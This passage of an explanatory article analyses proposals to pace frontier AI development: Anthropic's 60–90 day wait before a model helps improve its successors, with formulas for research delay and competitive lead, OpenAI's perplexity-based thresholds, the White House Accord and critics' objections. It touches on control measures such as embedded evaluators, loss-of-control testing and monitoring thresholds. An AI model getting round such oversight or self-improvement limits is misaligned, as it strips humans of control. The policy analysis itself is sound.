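The real delay would be shorter still, because the company can use its previous model during the wait. Suppose that the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one, and that the wait lasts *w* days. The old model does *w* days of work at the old speed, which the new one could have done in *w*/*k* days. The wait therefore delays research by

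*w*(1 − 1/*k*)

| Increase in research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1.25 | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| *k* = 2 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| *k* = 5 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If each generation doubled the speed of research, Anthropic's rule would delay the company by seven days per generation, or six weeks over six generations. A rule like this has little effect when models improve slowly and more when they improve quickly, which is when people most need time to examine them.

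The rule also limits how fast a chain of self-improvement can run. If a lab must wait 14 days before using each model to help build the next, it can complete at most 26 steps in a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it can complete at most four to six.

A company could avoid much of the rule by defining safety work broadly. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself what counts. Methods that help people understand a model often help them improve it too, so even an honest company would find some work hard to classify.

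### How a common rule removes the penalty

Suppose that a careful developer leads a rival by *L* weeks. It spends *a* weeks on extra safety work, and its rival spends *b* weeks. Its lead afterwards is

*L* − *a* + *b*

If a developer with a 13-week lead delays its release by six weeks and its rival doesn't wait, it keeps a seven-week lead. If its lead was only four weeks, it falls two weeks behind. If a common rule makes the rival wait six weeks too, the careful developer keeps its whole lead in both cases. If the rival can copy published safety methods and needs only two weeks to satisfy the rule, the careful developer loses four weeks of its lead, though the public gets two safer models.

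Amodei expects rivals to copy a careful company's good practices, partly because they compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. He writes in the November essay that this "race to the top" is not an attempt to finish a safe system before a competitor finishes a dangerous one.

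OpenAI did follow Anthropic once, by also promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the commitment excellent but says that neither lab has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei now says that voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. His five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News describe in detail, are:

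- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
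- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outsiders access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
- **A waiting period.** A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** Regulators could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but proposes no specific thresholds.

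Anthropic's CEO had already made part of this case in June, before the company had public shareholders to impress and before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

Of the five, the waiting period and the thresholds would do the most to make a careless rival wait. Testing would delay the rival only if regulators were willing to refuse permission. Embedded evaluators could tell regulators whether a company was really waiting, but wouldn't delay it by themselves.

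### OpenAI's thresholds and the White House Accord

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it as a set of agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had presented the idea for measuring those steps, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

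His measure is perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the *n* correct pieces the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, its perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ for models, and wants to use it along with other tests. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

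With a shared measure, a developer would know when its rival had to stop and improve its safeguards. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. One reason is that models divide text differently. One model might split a word into two pieces and give each a probability of one in four, while another treats the word as a single piece with a probability of one in 16. Both predict the whole word equally well, but the first model's perplexity for that word is four and the second's is 16.

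Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements that come from letting a model reason before it answers. Diario TI reports that OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Regulators could address some of these problems by choosing a secret set of texts and scoring every model on whole words or characters, but they would still need other tests for reasoning.

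OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no particular role. It leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Amodei called the perplexity measure a step towards a common way to measure capability, but he wants a public agency to set the thresholds.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than either plan. President Trump signed it on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may make careless conduct easier to discover, but it doesn't require anyone to wait.

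### Who might lose from a common rule

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks rules for frontier labs would protect the companies that are already ahead. He argues, according to Freedom Bunker, that large labs can afford many lawyers, so they will write the rules and keep newcomers out. The formula for the lead partly supports his argument, because an equal wait for everyone keeps the leader in front.

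Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers the objection for most startups but not for one about to reach the frontier. That startup could still sell its new model during the 60 to 90 days, because the waiting period restricts only the model's use in building successors. It would have more trouble paying for audits and assessments. To protect competition, a government could pay for these or let a newcomer reuse tests that others had developed.

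Le Pogam also asks who would oversee the regulator. Officials can make expensive mistakes, and Anthropic lost the use of two models for 18 days in June after the US government imposed export controls on them. Amodei wants the law to set out clear procedures for blocking a model. Such procedures would make a sudden order harder to justify, but they couldn't guarantee a good decision.

Chinese developers present a different problem, because an American law wouldn't bind them. Suppose American companies produce two much more capable generations of models a year, each of which doubles the speed of research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then set them back 60 to 90 days a year. If China didn't slow down, an American lead of six to 12 months would last between two and six years. If each generation did far more than double the speed of research, the lead could disappear in as little as a year.

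Amodei proposes restricting chip exports to China and Chinese remote access to foreign data centres while the United States tries to agree on safety measures with the Chinese government. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions. Chinese companies also learn from American models, so they might slow down somewhat if the Americans did. But without China's cooperation, a rule that lasted many years would eventually give Chinese companies the lead.

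Competition law makes a voluntary slowdown harder. If the leading AI companies agreed to release fewer models, they would look like a cartel, which restricts supply so that its members can charge more. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support." A law that orders each company to wait avoids this difficulty because the companies don't have to agree on anything. OpenAI's plan faces more of this difficulty because it depends on standards that the labs set together.

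The US government may not need new legislation to slow AI development. According to the AI Futures blog, it could already require American companies to pace frontier development with "essentially no further preparation." It is less certain whether courts would accept such an order, and Trump has spoken against slowing AI down.

Some critics think Amodei's plan would work but asks for too little. Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants it to stop, not just slow down. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

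A law could also be too easy to satisfy. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't get around, and he says Anthropic has already shown it will write one document for the law and another that it actually uses. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the regulations. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could demand more. A careless company that passed a weak federal test might still have to meet a stricter one in California, or pay for the damage it caused.
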